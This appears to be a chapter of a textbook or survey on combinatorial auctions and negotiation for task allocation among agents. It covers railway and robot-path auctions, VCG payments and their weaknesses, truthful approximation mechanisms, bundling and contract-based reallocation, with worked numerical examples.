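Railways suit this kind of auction because a train's journey is a bundle of rights to use track at certain times. Parkes and Ungar (2001), in *An Auction-Based Method for Decentralized Train Scheduling*, consider a line divided into territories, each with its own dispatcher that auctions the right to enter and leave at particular times. A train has to win matching times from all the dispatchers on its route.

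Time is continuous, so a train's bidder could never list all the times that would suit it. The bidding language therefore lets one bid cover a range of times. For example, a bidder can offer $100 for a train to enter at exactly 5 o'clock and leave by 10, or $150 for it to enter at 7 and leave by 12, but not both. The dispatcher then chooses how the train runs within those limits. Trains may meet or overtake each other in yards but not on single track, so the dispatcher has to check that a safe timetable exists for the bids it accepts.

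Prices follow the iBundle pattern, but each dispatcher stores them only on a grid with points 0.2 hours apart. A bid for a range of times has to meet only the lowest price in that range. In each round, a train uses a shortest-path calculation to find the cheapest way through all the territories, counting both prices and the cost of running early or late. These calculations took only a few seconds over the whole auction. Each train may send at most five bids per round.

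Parkes and Ungar compared the auction with a central program that knew every train's values and costs. Each train was worth about $200 if it ran, minus about $100 for every hour it departed or arrived off schedule. The table shows averages over ten random problems of each size. The central program had a time limit of one hour.

| Territories | Trains | Value, auction | Value, central solver | Seconds, auction | Seconds, central solver |
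|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | $850 | $895 | 15 | 97 |
| 2 | 10 | $1,893 | $1,699 | 792 | 1,438 |
| 2 | 15 | $1,737 | $2,097 | 2,568 | 2,022 |
| 3 | 5 | $842 | $854 | 15 | 1,161 |
| 3 | 10 | $1,855 | $1,561 | 1,192 | 2,442 |
| 3 | 15 | $2,632 | $1,177 | 2,039 | 2,495 |
| 4 | 5 | $768 | $898 | 27 | 886 |
| 4 | 10 | $1,832 | $1,106 | 944 | 2,378 |
| 4 | 15 | $2,162 | $1,132 | 2,448 | 3,155 |

The auction did better on five of the nine problem sizes, all with at least ten trains. With five trains, the central solver was ahead by between 1 and 14 percent of its own value. The central solver did poorly on large problems because of the time limit. With enough time, it would always do at least as well as the auction. The auction had an advantage because it split one large problem into small ones, and each dispatcher had to consider only the times that trains had bid for. The auction finished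 in 12 to 25 rounds on average.

Separate auctions for each territory bring back the exposure problem, because a train can win times in one territory that don't fit with what it gets in the next. With four territories and fifteen trains, the trains paid $2,142 on average for schedules worth $2,162. Parkes and Ungar take the high payments as a sign that some trains bought times they could not use, and expect the problem to grow with the number of territories.

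### Bidding for paths on a grid

Warehouse robots face a similar problem, since no two can be in the same place at the same time. Amir, Sharon and Stern (2015), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding as a Combinatorial Auction*, treat each combination of a place and a time step as an item, so a path to a robot's goal is a bundle. A path's value is a fixed reward for reaching the goal minus the path's cost. They set the reward at the number of robots times an upper limit on the cost of any one path. Leaving out a robot then never raises the total value, and the allocation with the highest total value also has the lowest total path cost.

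The number of bundles is a serious obstacle here. On an open grid, a robot that has to go ten steps east and ten steps north has 184,756 shortest paths. Each of Amir and colleagues' robots sends a diagram of the places it could be at each time step, with links showing where it can move next, instead of a list of paths. The diagram for this robot has 121 points, one for each cell it might cross, and counts as a single XOR bid on all the paths.

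The auction follows iBundle. All the paths in a diagram have the same length and the same price, so the auctioneer can raise the price of the whole diagram. A robot whose shortest paths take 3 steps starts by bidding only on those. If it loses and their price rises to 1, paths of 4 steps at a price of 0 become equally attractive, and it adds the diagram of those paths to its bid. Robots therefore consider detours only when others compete for their direct routes. A price increment equal to the lowest cost of a single move is small enough to guarantee the optimal solution.

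Choosing the winners is still hard when bids are compact, because the auctioneer has to find paths in the diagrams that don't collide. It searches the combinations of diagrams with a branching method adapted from Sandholm's. On standard test maps, the auction usually did better than conflict-based search and worse than increasing cost tree search, both leading optimal methods. The auction takes its diagrams from increasing cost tree search. For a cooperating team, it is therefore a reasonable alternative, though not the fastest. Its main advantage is that it can also handle robots with different owners and costs.

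### Learning values from a few answers

Price-based auctions let bidders decide which bundles to bid on. The auctioneer can instead choose which bundles to ask about, using a learned model of each bidder's values. It asks bidders about a few bundles each, fits the models to their answers, and finds the allocation that would be best if the models were right. It then asks bidders to value the bundles they would get in that allocation, and refits the models with the new answers included.

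The auctioneer can miss the cheapest plan if it only asks about bundles that already look good. Suppose it knows A's and B's prices for single cities on the line, and its first model adds them up. The model predicts 16 for A's trip to all three cities. The cheapest plan under the model sends A to P and Q and B to R, and asking A about that pair shows that the plan costs 10. If the auctioneer doesn't revise its estimate of 16, it never asks A about all three cities together and misses the plan that costs 7.

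*Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with neural networks that also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The auctioneer chooses which bundles to ask about using the most favorable value that is still plausible for each. In the line example, A's trip to all three cities could cost as little as 7, A's price for R alone, so the auctioneer would ask about it.

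They tested the method on simulated spectrum auctions with up to 100 value queries per bidder. With 18 or 42 licenses, the allocations lost less than half a percent of the best total value. With 98 licenses and ten bidders, the loss was about 8 percent. A bidder in the largest auction has about 3 × 10^29 possible bundles, so 100 answers cover almost none of them. The method works because the simulated values follow patterns that a model can learn, such as a preference for neighboring regions. The theorem rules out a guarantee for bidders whose values lack such patterns.

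A hundred value queries may still be too many for a company that needs a business plan to value each bundle. In *Machine Learning-powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their models on demand queries alone. Their auction announces one price per item, as real spectrum auctions do, and uses the models to choose prices likely to match demand with supply. In simulations, the auction was more efficient than the standard clock auction and needed fewer rounds.

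The two kinds of question work best together. A demand query shows which bundles a bidder prefers across the whole range but gives only limits on their value, while a value query gives the exact value of one bundle. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) starts with demand queries, then switches to value queries. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced the efficiency loss by up to a factor of ten and needed up to 58 percent fewer queries.

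Bidders might also find it easier to describe what they want in words. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues put a language model between the bidder and the auction. The model asks the bidder questions in plain language and works out values from the replies. In their simulations, this method reached nearly efficient allocations with about a fifth of the queries that a classical learning method needed. But the simulated bidders knew their own values, and an airline that has not yet worked out a schedule could not answer such questions.

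## Payments and honest bidding

If the auctioneer pays each winner its own bid, a haulage company that bids exactly its cost earns nothing even when it wins. Adding a margin makes winning less likely but more profitable. Suppose A, which can serve all three cities on the line for 7, expects B's bid for the same bundle to be anywhere from 7 to 11, with equal probability. If A bids x, it wins with probability (11 − x)/4 and then earns x − 7. Its best bid is 9, which earns 1 on average. But if B bids 8.50, B wins the work despite having the higher cost.

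The successive auction lets bidders overbid even more. In the last round, R adds only 2 to A's cost, but A can bid just under 5 for it because B bids 5. A can do the same in every round, since B's lowest bid is always its 5 for R. By bidding 4.99 for P, Q and R in turn, A collects 14.97 for a trip that costs it 7. B would have made the whole trip for 8, but it can't offer that price by bidding on single cities.

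A's plan fails if B also bids strategically. B could bid 4.90 for R in the first round and win it at a loss of 0.10. Q would then add only 2 to B's cost, and P only 1 more, so B could win both by bidding just under 4, which is A's cost for P. B would make a good profit, but the driving would total 8 instead of 7. Each agent's best bid depends on its guess about how the other will bid.

### VCG payments

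With VCG payments, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, agents don't need to guess each other's bids. The auctioneer picks the plan with the lowest total of bids. For each winner, it works out the lowest total it could have reached without that agent, subtracts the other agents' bids in the chosen plan, and pays the winner the difference.

On the line, A bids 7 for all three cities and wins them. Without A, B would do the work for 8. The other agents do nothing in the chosen plan, so the auctioneer subtracts 0 from 8 and pays A 8, which leaves A a profit of 1.

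If the agents start at 3 and 8 instead, A serves P and Q for 2 and B serves R for 1. Either agent could do everything alone for 4. The auctioneer therefore pays A 4 − 1 = 3 and B 4 − 2 = 2, and each earns a profit of 1.

The reason for honest bidding is visible in the formula for A's profit:

profit = (lowest total without A) − (other agents' bids in the chosen plan) − (A's true cost in the chosen plan)

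A's bids cannot change the first term. The other two terms add up to the cost of the chosen plan, counting A's work at its true cost and everyone else's at their bids. A earns the most when this sum is lowest. The auctioneer minimizes the same sum, but with A's reported costs in place of its true costs. So if A reports its true costs, the auctioneer picks the plan that is best for A, whatever the others bid.

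In the line example, A would still be paid 8 if it bid 6, but if it bid 8.50 it would lose the work and its profit of 1. If A's true cost were 9, it could win by bidding 7.50, but it would be paid 8 and make a loss of 1. An honest agent never makes a loss, because adding an agent cannot raise the lowest total.

The argument depends on the auctioneer wanting the lowest total cost. If it wants the shortest makespan, VCG payments support the wrong plan. Suppose five machines share five equal jobs, and one machine is slightly faster than the rest. The plan with the lowest total cost gives that machine all five jobs, which takes almost five times as long as sharing them. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) reports that Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács have proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism for n machines can guarantee a makespan less than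 n times the shortest.

### Faults of VCG payments

VCG payments can add up to more than a losing offer for the same work. Suppose a shipper has two loads. One carrier can take only the first load, for $100, and another can take only the second, also for $100. A third offers to take both for $400. The cheapest plan uses the two small carriers and costs $200. If either dropped out, the shipper would need the third carrier, so the shipper pays each small carrier $400 minus the other's $100, or $300. The total is $600, which is $200 more than the third carrier's offer.

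Ausubel and Milgrom (2001), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, show how losing bidders can exploit the Vickrey payment rule together. Suppose two identical items are for sale. Two small bidders each value one item at 5 and a second at nothing, while a large bidder values the pair at 20 and a single item at nothing. If everyone bids honestly, the large bidder wins and pays 10. But if the small bidders agree to bid 100 each, they win one item each and pay nothing. Without one of them, the other's bid of 100 would still beat the large bidder's 20, so neither appears to displace the large bidder. The total true value of the allocation falls from 20 to 10.

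One company can use the same trick under two names. Suppose the carrier offering $400 for both loads has one rival, whose cost is $300 per load. The rival loses the auction if it bids honestly. If it registers as two companies that each bid $0 for one load, the shipper pays each of them $400, and the rival makes a $200 profit after its $600 in costs.

Core-selecting payments address both problems. They rule out any outcome in which the auctioneer and some group of bidders could make a deal they all prefer. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) proves that under such payments losing bidders cannot all profit from colluding, and that a bidder using false names never earns more than it would by bidding honestly under VCG.

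In the example with two small carriers, core-selecting payments limit their combined payment to $400. But a carrier's payment then depends on its own bid. If the shipper takes an equal amount off each VCG payment, each small carrier gets $200. If one of them bids $150 instead of its honest bid of $100, its VCG payment is $300 and the other's is $250. The shipper then takes $75 off each, so the carrier that bid dishonestly gets $225.

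Ausubel and Milgrom list further faults. Two bidders can pay very different prices for the same thing. Suppose two bidders each bid 12 for either of two identical items, but the first bids 13 for the pair and the second bids 20. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1. Winners may also worry that the auctioneer, or someone they negotiate with later, will use the values they have revealed.

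Honest bidding also stops being the best strategy when a buyer has a limited budget. In another of their examples, a buyer values one item at 5 and a pair at 10 but can spend only 6. If its rival bids 3 for one item and 7 for the pair, the buyer must bid at least 4 for a single item to win anything. If the rival instead bids 3 and 5, the buyer can win both items, but only if it bids less than 3 for a single one, so no set of bids is best in both cases.

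### Honest bids under a size limit

A limit on bundle size can leave a VCG payment undefined. Suppose each agent on the line may win only one bundle of at most two cities. The plan with the lowest total, 10, sends A to P and Q, and B to R. A's payment depends on the lowest total without A, but B can take only two cities, so no plan without A serves all three.

The auctioneer can fill the gap with a fallback price that it sets before the auction, such as 20 per city from an outside carrier. Without A, B would serve Q and R for 7 and the outside carrier would serve P, for a total of 27, so A gets 27 − 5 = 22. Without B, the total would be 25, so B gets 25 − 5 = 20. Honest bidding is still the best strategy, but the auctioneer pays 42 for work that costs 10. Every increase of 1 in the fallback price also raises each payment by 1.

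More competition solves this. If another agent at 12 has the same costs as B, there is a plan without the outside carrier whichever agent is left out. The auctioneer then pays A 13 − 5 = 8 and pays 5 to whichever of the other two serves R.

Under OR bids, a size limit gives agents a reason to lie. Agents can win several bundles, so payments need no fallback. The auctioneer again sends A to P and Q. Without A, B's cheapest bids for all three cities add up to 13, so A is paid 13 minus B's bid of 5 for R, which is 8, and earns 3. But if A bids 2 for R instead of its true cost of 7, the cheapest combination gives A all three cities for 5 + 2 = 7. The auctioneer then pays A 13, the trip to all three cities costs A 7, and A earns 6.

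A's false bid also produces the best plan, because R really adds 2 once A is at Q. The limit prevents A from stating this honestly. But the false bid brings back the exposure problem. If there were also an agent at 3, it would win P and Q, and A would have to drive 7 to R for a payment of 3. Honest bidding is safe under VCG payments only if an agent's bids can express its true cost for every set of tasks it might win.

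### VCG payments with approximate winners

VCG payments also require the auctioneer to find the best combination of bids, which can take too long in a large auction. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, shows how using a faster, approximate method instead affects honest bidding.

In one example, Red bids 10 for item a, Green bids 19 for a and b together, and Blue bids 8 for b. The auctioneer accepts bids in order of price per item, highest first, skipping any that overlap with a bid already accepted. Red's price per item is 10, Green's is 9.5 and Blue's is 8, so the auctioneer accepts Red's and Blue's bids for a total of 18, although Green's bid alone is worth 19.

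To calculate Red's VCG payment, the auctioneer runs the method again without Red. Green wins with 19, so Red's presence lowers the others' total value by 19 − 8 = 11. Red would therefore pay 11 for an item it values at 10. It does better by bidding 9, because Green then ranks first and Red pays nothing.

Red's profit is still the total value of the chosen allocation minus an amount that Red cannot influence. But the auctioneer no longer maximizes that total, so Red can gain by lying if the lie leads the method to a better allocation. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) notes that VCG payments do not usually make an approximation method truthful.

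### Fixing the allowed allocations in advance

Some approximation methods, called maximal in range, remain truthful with VCG payments. The auctioneer draws up a list of allowed allocations before seeing any bids, then finds the exact best allocation on that list. It uses the same list when it leaves out each winner to work out the payments. The argument for honest bidding still holds because the auctioneer maximizes the total over every allocation that can occur. The simplest case is selling all the items as one lot. Another is the limit of one bundle of at most two cities, with a fixed fallback price.

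*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) shows that there is essentially no other way to keep VCG payments truthful. It also proves that any such bundle auction that doesn't always find the best allocation will behave unreasonably in some cases. For example, if one buyer wants only item a, another wants only item b, and everything sells as one lot, one buyer gets nothing even though nobody else wanted its item.

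The list of allocations must be short enough for bidders to price but always include a good one. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) compares ways to build it. One way allows only small bundles, plus the option of selling everything to one bidder. Another groups the items into k lots and lets bidders win any combination of lots, which gives each bidder 2^k − 1 bundles to price.

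With about a million prices, a bidder can cover every bundle of one or two items out of 1,000, but not every bundle of three. If the items are grouped into twenty lots of 50, the same number of prices covers every combination of lots. But if two bidders want different items in the same lot, only one of them can win.

Qiu and Weinberg reduce this conflict by using many different groupings. If four items are assigned to four lots at random, they all land in different lots about 9 percent of the time (4!/4⁴). With 100 random groupings, the chance that none separates the four items is about 1 in 19,000. Each bidder still wins a combination of lots, which can now come from any one of the groupings.

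They then show that the list must include a good allocation. The proof takes the best allocation of m items and considers two kinds of bidders, where k is a number that the auctioneer chooses:

- At most m/(2k) bidders get more than 2k items each. Selling everything to the one with the highest value achieves at least a share 2k/m of what these bidders' bundles are worth.
- The proof divides the other bidders into at most m/(2k) groups so that no group gets more than 4k items in total. One group accounts for at least a share 2k/m of these bidders' value. Some grouping puts all of that group's items into separate lots, so the auctioneer can give each of its bidders everything it had in the best allocation.

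The better of these two options is worth at least k/m of the best total. The number of prices grows exponentially with k, so k can be only about log m if that number is to stay manageable. The auction then guarantees roughly (log m)/m of the best total. Qiu and Weinberg prove that no auction of this type can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

### Bundles that bidders choose for themselves

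In the auctions so far, the auctioneer imposes the restriction. In *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001) study when bidders would restrict themselves in an ordinary VCG auction that accepts bids on every bundle. Each bidder reports its true values, but only for bundles on a certain list. The list forms a bundling equilibrium if no bidder can gain by bidding differently while the others stick to the list.

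Their example of a list that fails covers four items, a, b, c and d. The list contains a alone, d alone, the bundles abc and bcd, and the full set. Suppose one bidder wants a, another wants d and a third wants b and c together. If the third keeps to the list, it has to bid on abc or bcd, which overlap the others' bids, so it may win nothing while b and c remain unsold. If it bids on b and c directly, it gets them for free.

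Holzman and colleagues prove that a list of bundles works for any number of bidders exactly when it follows two rules. If a bundle is on the list, the set of all the other items must be too. If two listed bundles don't overlap, their union must also be listed. Under these rules, when the others bid only on listed bundles, the items left over also form a listed bundle, so a bidder gains nothing by bidding on anything else.

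A list of all single items and pairs breaks the first rule once there are four or more items. If the other bidders bid only on single items and pairs, a bidder that wants the three remaining items should bid on them as one bundle. The auction therefore has to enforce any size limit.

Grouping the items into lots satisfies both rules. The table shows the trade-off for 100 items in equal lots. The last column gives the largest factor by which the best possible total can exceed the total with lots, according to the bounds that Holzman and colleagues prove.

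| Lots | Bundles each bidder prices | Best total divided by total with lots, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 30 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 14 |

With k equal lots of m items, the factor is at most m/√k. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many lots, which raises the number of bundles to about the fourth power.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose 21 items form seven lots of three, and each of seven bidders wants one item from each of three lots. Their choices can be arranged so that no two bidders want the same item but any two need a common lot. The auctioneer could then satisfy all seven bidders if they bid on individual items, but only one if they bid on lots. Making the lots unequal, with one of two items, one of four and five of three, lowers the worst case from a factor of 7 to 6.

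Lists of bundles that are not built from lots can do slightly better. Holzman and colleagues split the items into two halves and allow any bundle with equally many items from each half. In the best allocation, the winners fall into two groups, those with at least as many items from the first half as from the second and those with fewer. The auctioneer can satisfy everyone in either group by adding items to their bundles from the half they have fewer from. One of the groups accounts for at least half of the total value, so the loss is at most a factor of 2.

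For twenty items, this list has 184,756 bundles, while any grouping into lots needs at least 262,144 for the same guarantee. But with m items, any list in a bundling equilibrium needs at least 2^k bundles to guarantee at least k/m of the best total, so its size still grows exponentially. With 100 items, guaranteeing a fifth of the best total takes over a million bundles.

Allowing fewer bundles can also raise the seller's revenue. Suppose two buyers want different items, and each values their item at 1. If they can bid on single items, both win and neither pays anything. If they can bid only on the pair, one of them wins and pays 1, but the total value falls from 2 to 1. If two buyers wanted each item, the seller would earn 2 from single items and only 1 from the pair.

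### A greedy auction for bidders who want one bundle

Lehmann and colleagues keep the quick method and change the payments. Their auction is for single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle and have no use for part of it. They mention a report that bidders for timber harvesting rights in New Zealand were almost single-minded, since each typically wanted all the locations in one area.

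The auctioneer picks the winners by the square-root ranking described earlier, in which a bid's score is its price divided by the square root of its number of items. To set a winner's payment, the auctioneer finds the highest-scoring bid that lost only because of that winner. The winner pays the price that would give its own bid the same score, or nothing if there is no such bid. Losers pay nothing.

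In the example with Red, Green and Blue, Green's bid of 19 for two items now scores 19/√2 = 13.4 and comes first. The highest-scoring bid that Green blocks is Red's, which scores 10, so Green pays 10 × √2 = 14.14. With VCG payments and an exact choice of winners, Green would have paid 18.

A winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, an amount that depends only on the other bids. A bidder whose bundle is worth more than this amount wins by bidding honestly and cannot lower the payment by bidding less. If the bundle is worth less, the bidder could win only by paying more than the bundle is worth. Asking for extra items never lowers the payment, and asking for only part of the bundle is useless.

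The ranking guarantees 1/√m of the best total because an accepted bid can block only a limited amount of value. Suppose the auctioneer accepts a bid of 2 for four of 100 items, which has a score of 1. This bid can block at most four bids from the best allocation, because each blocked bid must include one of the four items. None of the blocked bids scores above 1, and their total price is highest if they split the 100 items evenly, with each covering 25 items at a price of at most 5. The auctioneer therefore gives up at most 20 in return for 2. The same calculation gives a factor of at most √100 = 10 for an accepted bid of any size, and no fast method is likely to improve on that by much.

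An auctioneer that buys work can use the same rule if it fixes an outside price for each task in advance. It scores each bid by how much the bid would save against those prices, and pays each winner the highest amount that winner could have bid and still won. The guarantee then applies to the saving.

The auction stops being truthful if a bidder wants more than one bundle. Lehmann and colleagues give an example in which bids are ranked by price per item. Red bids 12 for item a. Green values a at 10, b at 10 and the pair at 30. If Green bids honestly, it wins the pair, pays 24 and gains 6. If it lowers its bid for the pair to 23, Red wins a, and Green gets b for nothing and gains 10. The total value of the allocation falls from 30 to 22.

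No other payment rule can repair this. Suppose Red bids 10 for item a, and Green has one value for b and another for the pair. Ranking by price per item gives Green the pair if it bids more than 20 for it, and otherwise gives it b, as long as it bids less than 10 for b. Green's payment for each outcome has to be a fixed number, or Green could lower it by changing its bid. Two cases put conflicting demands on the difference between the payments:

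- If Green values b at almost 10 and the pair at just over 20, it has to prefer the pair. The pair may therefore cost at most about 10 more than b.
- If Green values b at 0 and the pair at just under 20, it has to prefer b. The pair must therefore cost at least about 20 more than b.

A truck that could take many different groups of cities is in Green's position, so this auction does not suit most haulage companies.

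### Truthful auctions with limited communication

An auctioneer can often guarantee a much better result when it can count on honest bids than when it must give bidders a reason to be honest. The table compares the known guarantees for selling m items when total communication can grow no faster than a fixed power of m. Each entry is the factor by which the best possible total value can exceed the auction's total value, with constant multipliers omitted where the factor depends on m.

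| Bidders' values | Honesty assumed | Truthful, no randomness | Truthful, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | √m | m/log m | √m |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) | (log log m)³ |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) | log log m |

Subadditive bidders never value a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. An XOS bidder has several price lists for single items and values a bundle at the highest total on any one list. XOS is not the same as the XOR rule for bids. Haulage costs have positive synergy, so they usually belong in the first row.

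*The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) gives the figures for honest bidders. The auctions without randomness are Qiu and Weinberg's, and they fix the allowed allocations in advance. For bidders with any values, *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2016) describes a randomized auction by Dobzinski and colleagues that matches the factor for honest bidders.

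For subadditive and XOS bidders, the best randomized auctions rely on posted prices. A bidder that can only take or leave items at fixed prices has no reason to misreport its values if its answers don't affect those prices. In *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (2020), the auctioneer assigns each bidder to a random round and tries a set of item prices in each round. It picks one round at random in advance and makes only that round's sales final. The auctioneer uses earlier rounds to find good prices for later ones, but each bidder takes part only once, so its answers don't affect the prices it is offered.

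*Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) reduced the factor for XOS bidders from (log log m)² to log log m. Its prices build on the idea of a price at which each item sells about half the time. This price is easier to learn from a few bidders than an average value, because rare, very high values can distort an average.

With 1,024 items and constants ignored, the factor for bidders with any values is 32 if they are assumed to be honest and 102 in the truthful auction without randomness. For XOS bidders, the truthful auctions have factors of about 10 without randomness and 3.3 with it. For subadditive bidders, the randomized factor would be about 37, which is worse than 10, so randomness helps only in far larger sales.

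Researchers have proved much less about whether truthful auctions must lose this much. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, settles the question for a strict form of truthfulness, in which honest bidding must be best even if the other bidders behave senselessly. This requirement matters in auctions with several rounds, because a rival could respond generously to one opening bid and spitefully to another. Qiu proves that no such auction without randomness can beat a factor of about m/log m when bidders may have any values, and the auction of Qiu and Weinberg achieves this factor.

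The strict requirement weakens the guarantee on the allocation even for bidders with gross substitutes, who never lose interest in some items because others become more expensive. If honesty has to be best only when the others also bid consistently with some set of values, an auction with VCG payments can find the best allocation for these bidders with limited communication. Under the strict requirement, the factor has to grow at least like (m/log m)^(1/7), which is slow and reaches about 5 for a million items if constants are ignored.

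For the ordinary kind of honesty, the proven gaps are small. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) prove that with three bidders, each either subadditive or single-minded, truthful auctions without randomness need exponential communication to guarantee 36.6 percent of the best total, while honest bidders can reach half of it with little communication. Qiu and colleagues show that this result does not extend to large numbers of bidders. With many bidders, even honest ones can't guarantee more than about a third of the best total with limited communication, so a limit of 36.6 percent no longer separates truthful auctions from honest bidding.

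## Trading tasks after the first allocation

In the earlier example with robots at 0 and 2 and targets X at 1 and Y at 3, the successive auction gave robot 2 both targets, for a total distance of 3 instead of 2. Robot 2 can repair this afterwards by passing X to robot 1, which shortens robot 2's route by 2 and lengthens robot 1's by only 1.

Self-interested agents can make the same trade for money. If giving up a task saves one agent more than the task adds to another agent's cost, any payment between the two amounts leaves both better off, and the total cost falls by the difference. For example, the separate auctions for the three cities on the line left A with P and Q, and B with R, for a total of 10. B saves 5 by giving up R, and A can add it for 2. If B pays A 3.50 to take it, each gains 1.50 and the total falls to 7, the lowest possible.

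### Dispatch centers that trade deliveries

Sandholm (1993) built a system called TRACONET on this principle. Its agents are the dispatch centers of different companies. Each center has its own vehicles and is responsible for deliveries from certain factories, but their service areas overlap, so one center can often make another's delivery.

The messages follow the contract net protocol, with prices added. Each center first plans routes for its own deliveries. It then picks one delivery, estimates how much it would save by not making it, and announces that amount as the maximum it will pay another center to take the delivery. The announcement goes only to centers that work in the area where the delivery ends. Those centers estimate their marginal cost for the delivery and bid that amount if it is below the maximum. After a fixed wait, the announcing center accepts the lowest bid. In the tests,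 the price was halfway between that bid and the maximum.

Bids are binding, and a center may have several open at once, so it can't be sure what a new delivery would cost. When A has an open bid for P on the line, Q will cost it 1 if it wins P and 5 otherwise. Bidding 5 for Q is safe, while bidding 1 is more likely to win but loses money if A doesn't get P. TRACONET's centers ignored their open bids and calculated each delivery's cost from their current routes, so they sometimes had to accept deliveries that had become unprofitable. When Sandholm allowed only one announcement and one bid at a time, every center's costs fell steadily, but they took more negotiation cycles to fall as far.

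A center can also announce several deliveries as one cluster. If two customers are next door, dropping either one saves almost nothing because the truck still has to visit the other, but dropping both saves the trip. One of Sandholm's rules therefore adds the next stop on the route to an announcement if dropping both deliveries would save more than a set multiple of what dropping the first alone would save.

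Sandholm tested the system on a week of real data from five dispatch centers in Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. The centers had 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles in total. Trading reduced their total transport costs by 17 percent compared with the routes each center had planned using a quick insertion method. The test doesn't show how much a single planner in charge of all 77 vehicles could have saved.

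### Where single trades get stuck

Suppose B holds all three cities on the line, at a cost of 8. The best plan gives all three to A at a cost of 7, but smaller trades do not lead to that plan.

| Cities that B passes to A | B saves | A's added cost |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 5 |
| R | 0 | 7 |
| P, Q | 3 | 5 |
| P, R | 1 | 7 |
| Q, R | 0 | 7 |
| P, Q, R | 8 | 7 |

Only trading all three tasks together is profitable, because B then doesn't have to set out at all. Sandholm calls an allocation k-optimal if no two agents can profit from one passing k tasks to the other at once. The allocation before this trade is 1-optimal and 2-optimal but not 3-optimal.

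The order of the trades also matters. Suppose A starts with P, and B with Q and R, for a total cost of 11. The most profitable single trade moves P to B, which lowers A's cost by 4 and raises B's by only 1. The total falls to 8, and no single trade can then reduce it further. If B had passed Q to A instead, the total would have fallen by only 1 at first, but B could then have passed R to A as well and brought the total down to 7.

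In 1998, Sandholm added three kinds of contract to the single-task trade, and a fifth that combines all four. The table shows the number of possible contracts of each kind when five agents hold four tasks each.

| Contract | What changes hands | Possible contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task | One task, from one agent to another | 80 |
| Cluster | Two or more tasks, from one agent to another | 220 |
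| Swap | One task in each direction between two agents | 160 |
| Multi-agent | Single tasks among three or more agents | 1,280 in rings of three alone |
| Combined (OCSM) | Any number of tasks among any number of agents | about 9.5 × 10^13 |

Swaps are useful when agents are full. In the example with X and Y, if each robot can take only one target, and robot 2 has X while robot 1 has Y, the total is 4. Neither robot has room for a second target, but swapping targets lowers the total to 2.

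Some trades need more than two agents. Suppose three trucks each have room for one load and hold one that costs 5 to carry. Truck 1 could carry truck 2's load for 1, truck 2 could carry truck 3's for 1, and truck 3 could carry truck 1's for 1. The remaining load would cost each truck 10. If any two trucks swap, their combined cost rises from 10 to 11, but if all three trade so that each takes the load it can carry for 1, the total falls from 15 to 3.

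Each of the four simple types can improve some allocations that the other three can't, but there are also allocations that none of the four can improve, even though a cheaper one exists. The combined contract can improve any allocation that isn't the cheapest, because a single contract can move every task to its place in the cheapest plan, and the agents can divide the saving so that everyone gains. Since every trade lowers the total cost and there are only finitely many allocations, agents that keep trading this way must eventually reach the cheapest one.

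Vidal's *Task Allocation Search* points out that the best allocation is always one contract away, but nobody knows which contract. The 9.5 × 10^13 combined contracts in the table cover every way to divide twenty tasks among five agents except the current one. An auctioneer choosing winners faces the same number of options, but here no single party has all the prices. The agents could accept any profitable contract instead of looking for the best one, but they might then pass through a very large number of allocations before reaching the optimum.

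Simpler contracts don't guarantee a short sequence of trades either. Agents can reach the best plan with at most one single-task contract per task by moving each task directly to its final place, but some of these moves may raise the total cost. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* gives cases in which agents can reach an allocation through trades that are all improvements, but the number of trades needed grows exponentially with the number of items.

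### Mixing single and cluster trades

Since agents rarely have time to reach the optimum, Andersson and Sandholm (1999), in *Time-Quality Tradeoffs in Reallocative Negotiation with Combinatorial Contract Types*, compared how close to it the four simple contract types get. They used a travelling salesman problem with several agents, who could pay each other to take over cities. The agents searched systematically through the possible contracts of one type and made the profitable ones.

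Single-task contracts gave the best allocations when there were many agents relative to the number of cities, but cluster contracts did better when few agents shared many cities. This is probably because an agent with many cities tends to have several close together and saves little by giving up only one of them. An agent with one or two cities has hardly any clusters to offer.

Andersson and Sandholm (2000), in *Contract type sequencing for reallocative negotiation*, then let the agents switch between contract types in a set order. Sequences of several types reached significantly better allocations than any single type, and did so sooner. The best sequences used only single-task and cluster contracts. Swaps and multi-agent contracts quickly led to poor allocations where no further trade of the same type was profitable.

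A swap doesn't change how many tasks each agent has, so swaps alone can't correct an allocation that gives one agent too many. If A holds one city on the line and B holds two, swaps can't bring the total below 11.

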